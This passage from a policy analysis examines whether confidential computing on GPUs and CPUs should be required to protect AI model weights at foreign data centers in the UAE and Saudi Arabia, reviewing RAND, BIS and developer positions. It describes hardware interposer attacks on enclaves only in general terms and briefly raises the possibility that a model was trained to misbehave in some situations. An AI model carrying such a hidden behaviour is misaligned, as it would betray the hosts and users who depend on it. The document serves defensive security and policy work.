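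A foreign contract should let the developer keep the key in a TEE on the developer's own premises. Copying the requirement about the key word for word could put the key on the host's hardware. The requirement about outputs would also rule out splitting a model between the campus and the developer's data center, because the campus would have to send out intermediate values.

RAND acknowledged that confidential computing on GPUs might not be ready for production in mid-2024, but listed it as urgent anyway. SecurityWeek reported at the time that RAND thought it should be standard.

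RAND's later advice is less demanding. Its *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, recommends ready-made products such as AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and several cloud services, but no GPU products. The guide also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 interposer attacks disproved that for the recommended Intel and AMD products. A host could follow this guide by protecting only its CPUs, leaving the weights in GPUs that an administrator could read.

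### What the developers have said and done

In May 2024, OpenAI published a list of security measures that advanced AI would need, starting with extending trusted computing "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves." Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from the same month, included confidential computing on Google's own TPU chips in its highest security level. Google DeepMind considered that level roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5, at which people generally can't access the weights even when several cooperate.

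At an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not support confidential computing, and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap. Google's cloud does rent out NVIDIA GPUs that support it.

Since its statement, OpenAI has announced deals with two more chip makers, AMD and Broadcom, in October 2025, for chips arriving from 2026. According to elsiejang1, AMD's GPUs had no protected environment of their own. OpenAI has also agreed to run services in Abu Dhabi, but no public terms show whether the servers there will use confidential mode.

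Anthropic went further than either in June 2025, when it published the design for confidential inference with Pattern Labs. The design includes a fallback that connects accelerators without a TEE of their own to a protected processor, though the two companies acknowledge that this isn't fully secure. That limitation matters to Anthropic because it runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so strict protection in Abu Dhabi would achieve little if the same model ran without it at another foreign site.

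All three documents describe what a developer should build, but none is a promise to a government or a condition that a host has accepted.

### Proposals for the export program

Executive Order 14320, from July 2025, created the American AI Exports Program. The program invites companies to propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for approved countries. The order calls for measures to secure the models but doesn't specify any.

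In October 2025, the Commerce Department asked the public nearly thirty questions about how to run the program. In a comment that December, elsiejang1 argued that confidential computing on accelerators is relevant to three of them: how to judge the parts of a package, which factors affect national security, and how to promote American technical standards abroad. Because the feature is both a hardware capability and a security measure, elsiejang1 argued, a package containing frontier weights should at least address it. The comment was a request for the government to consider the feature, not to require it.

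A government that wanted to require confidential computing would have no official US standard to cite. NIST has published guidance on hardware security in its IR 8320 series since 2021, but at the start of 2026 none of the series covered accelerators. The part on TEEs covers processors and virtual machines. NIST last updated its confidential computing guidance in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the first GPU with the feature. A regulator could write its own definition, but definitions might then differ between contracts, and vendors would have no common standard to test against.

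Other proposals would attach more general conditions. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chavez (2025) recommends three layers of control. Agreements between governments would set the limits of cooperation, a standard US approval program would set security rules for data centers, and contracts between companies would apply those rules day to day. For countries whose legal systems can't support oversight, Chavez would add direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and limited access to the strongest models.

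Chavez does not mention confidential computing, but a developer could require it in the contracts and specify the chips and firmware versions. A key broker can then prevent some thefts by withholding the weight key, while a contract alone provides for penalties only after a theft.

Policy researchers have also proposed penetration tests, encrypted storage for weights and checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power in the Gulf. Encrypted storage alone would not protect weights in use. In 2025, Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring security features on exported chips, including a way to verify their location. Location checks would help catch smuggling, but a chip that stays on the campus would pass even while its owner was attacking it.

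### What the Gulf deals require

The publicly available terms vary widely. The table uses Chavez's survey for the deals, Just Security for the licenses, and the text of the July 2026 rule.

| Arrangement | Who runs the servers | Security terms the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Microsoft, in G42's buildings | Export compliance, customer checks, a joint committee, penalties |
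| Stargate UAE, 2025 | American firms run the AI systems, and G42 the buildings | A general partnership between the governments |
| AWS and Humain, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | AWS runs the cloud software | None |
| NVIDIA and Humain, 2025 | Humain | None |
| US chip licenses, November 2025 | G42 and Humain | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", with no published text |
| US rule for the UAE, July 2026 | Approved agencies and companies | A list of who may receive chips |

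Microsoft's deal with G42 has the most detailed terms. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement that both governments helped negotiate. G42 agreed to keep out Chinese customers. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside G42's data center that isolates the chips and weights physically and in software.

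Such a vault would address the attacks that confidential computing handles worst, because G42's technicians couldn't reach the servers unnoticed. But the vault would still be inside a building that G42 owns. Microsoft has not published the agreement, which appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates there.

Stargate UAE, the campus in the running example, has weaker public terms. It had no assurance agreement of this kind when Chavez wrote in October 2025. The US and UAE governments had discussed letting up to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs a year into the UAE, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American firms. Chavez expected the licenses to bar Chinese technology and staff, and to require logs, audits and US inspections. An inspector could check that the GPUs were still in their racks, but would have to open the servers and know what to look for to notice an interposer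 under a memory module.

That November, the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. These licenses are the most likely place for an unpublished confidential computing requirement, because the government did not release their security conditions.

### The Validated End-User program

The Data Center Validated End-User program, which began in 2024, has the most detailed US security rules for weights abroad. Through it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, approves data center operators in advance, so they can receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS says applicants must describe their physical and logical security and agree to on-site reviews. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an approval letter could add conditions,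 such as barring certain people from the site.

In January 2025, BIS added guidelines for these operators as part of a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Among other things, an approved operator must

- store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that hold no other organization's data;
- set a limit on how fast data can leave through each interface that reaches the weights;
- install software and hardware that "detect and defeat tampering";
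- have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips;
- keep roving guards on site, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes;
- pass a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, that interface may offer only a narrow, reviewed set of functions, such as answering prompts. For the 1 TB model, six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the threshold is

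10¹² ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

The campus's 10-gigabit link is about 20,000 times faster, so it would have to go through such an interface.

The BIS guidelines do not mention confidential computing or remote attestation. The closest wording is the line about tampering, which an operator could satisfy with seals on the server lids. The guidelines also require operators to follow a National Security Agency information sheet on deploying AI securely, but do not reproduce its advice.

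The larger problem for a developer is that the guidelines make the operator responsible for nearly everything. If G42 became an approved operator, it would monitor the network, employ the guards and hire the assessor. The guidelines screen operators for foreign influence, but only for ties to China, Macau and other restricted countries. They are meant to stop a trusted operator from losing chips or weights to China, not to protect weights from the operator itself, as confidential computing is.

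The guidelines also have little practical force in the Gulf. BIS (2025) gave operators a year, until January 2026, to meet the main security requirements, but announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. The guidelines were still in the federal code in late August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows. Chavez found no sign that BIS had approved any Gulf operator, perhaps because the conditions were too strict or both sides preferred custom deals.

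### The July 2026 rule

The current US rule for the UAE requires less. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may receive advanced chips without a license, including UAE government agencies, among them the armed forces; eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle; and G42 and its cloud company, Core42. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. The rule sets no security standard for the data centers and does not mention model weights or confidential computing.

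Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Just Security argues that the change removed the conditions attached to earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China. The text of the rule supports this argument, because a company that no longer needs a license no longer has license conditions to obey. However, a company with a Chinese parent still needs a license even if it is in the UAE (Mondaq, 2026).

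Core42 and G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again, and the Commerce Secretary will decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The US government could use that review to add a requirement for the weights. A change of ownership would give American courts more power over G42, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the state could order the staff to cooperate.

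Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the UAE, so BIS can still attach conditions to each license for Humain. A confidential computing requirement would be easier to impose there than in the UAE, where the US government has given up most of its leverage until April.

### Deployments outside the Gulf

No confidential computing requirement is publicly known elsewhere either. Before the data center program, BIS had approved validated end users only in China and India, and confidential computing does not appear in any of its data center rules for other countries.

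In Europe, the host side is pushing for safeguards. Bleu in France sells Microsoft's cloud under local control, and T-Systems in Germany does something similar with Google's. Because Europeans worry about depending on American companies, the terms of these sovereign clouds focus on local jurisdiction and access to data. A developer that put its weights in one would face a milder form of the problem on the campus, since a local company would help run the servers. Confidential computing could protect both sides by hiding the weights from the local operator and the customers' data from the American one.

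The closest thing to a working requirement is a condition that private companies can set themselves. Under NVIDIA's reference design for customers' servers, a model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until a machine passes attestation. A developer could impose the same condition in Abu Dhabi without a law, but if it acts alone it risks losing the contract to a rival that asks for less. That risk is the main argument for a government rule.

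### Who wants what

Developers want secrecy, but a public requirement could delay a launch. A strict rule would also exclude chips without documented support for confidential computing, which at the start of 2026 included Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

The host wants to know what software runs in its country. A government that uses the model for public services may worry that the software sends data abroad or follows a foreign government's orders. Local data law strengthens the host's position. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) describes a Saudi law that requires businesses to store personal data in the country and restricts transfers abroad. Hosting the model locally satisfies such a law, but confidential computing prevents the state from inspecting what happens inside the machine.

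Attestation can settle part of this conflict, since a host that can audit and rebuild the serving program can check where the program sends data. The host still can't inspect the weights, so it can't rule out that the developer trained the model to behave badly in certain situations. Leases are harder for the host to accept because they let a foreign company switch off a ministry's model within hours. A host government might reasonably insist on a second supplier or a fallback model in return.

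Confidential computing could also conflict with American monitoring requirements. The Validated End-User guidelines require operators to log how customers use their systems, and the Gulf licenses were expected to do the same. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows a channel that only the customer and the model can read, which would hide misuse from American inspectors as well as from the host. The serving program could produce limited logs inside the CVM, such as the number of tokens each customer used, but the parties would have to agree on what to log before the developer built the image.

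A requirement would help vendors that already offer confidential computing, NVIDIA most of all at first, and hurt those that don't. Humain plans a 100-megawatt data center with AMD's Instinct MI450 GPUs, which a Saudi requirement could exclude unless AMD documented equivalent protection. But NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because a single customer asked, according to elsiejang1, so a requirement covering hundreds of thousands of chips would probably push its competitors to catch up.

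### What a testable requirement would contain

A clause that said only "the host shall use confidential computing" would be nearly useless, because a host could meet it by protecting the processors alone. The parties need to agree on requirements that can be checked and on how to check them. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Subject | Wording that is hard to test | Wording that is easier to test | Test |
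|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "The host uses confidential computing" | Every processor and GPU that handles the weights runs in confidential mode, with debugging off and encryption between GPUs | Turn the mode off on one GPU, and check that the broker refuses a harmless test key |
| Control of the key | "Keys are stored securely" | The developer runs the verifier and the broker outside the host's country | The host tries to start the model without the developer's approval |
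| Firmware | "The host keeps its systems up to date" | The broker refuses any version more than 21 days behind a security fix | Request the test key from a server with older firmware |
| Cutoff | "The developer can end access" | Servers stop answering within 24 hours of a refusal | Disconnect a server and time it |
| Physical attack | "The hardware resists tampering" | A laboratory with five identical servers, $100,000 and three months fails to extract a test key | An independent laboratory tries, and repeats the test for each new type of chip |

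The first four tests are inexpensive, and a developer could run them before a site opened and at unannounced times afterward. They would show that the setup works if the host is honest, but a host with a stolen attestation key could pass all four, so the test of physical attacks matters most.

Current Intel servers would probably fail that test, because researchers have already used about a hundredth of that budget to extract an attestation key from one. It is less certain whether AMD's newest processors would fail. A government that adopted the clause today would therefore have to either keep the most valuable models off the campus or lower the standard and require guards and sealed racks to compensate.

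The laboratory should buy its servers from the same supplier as the campus, so that the host can't provide specially hardened ones. It should also report its results to the developer and the regulator before publishing, because a successful attack would work on the campus too. The US government already sets physical tests for security modules under FIPS 140, and NIST would need to write a counterpart for servers that covers interposers, voltage glitches and old firmware.

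The clause must also set the consequences of a security failure. If a laboratory broke the chips' security in the second year of a four-year contract, the developer would want to withdraw its newest model at once, and the host would want the service it had paid for. A contract could let the developer substitute an older model at a reduced price agreed in advance. Without such a term, the developer would have to choose between breaching the contract and leaving the weights on servers it knew were vulnerable.
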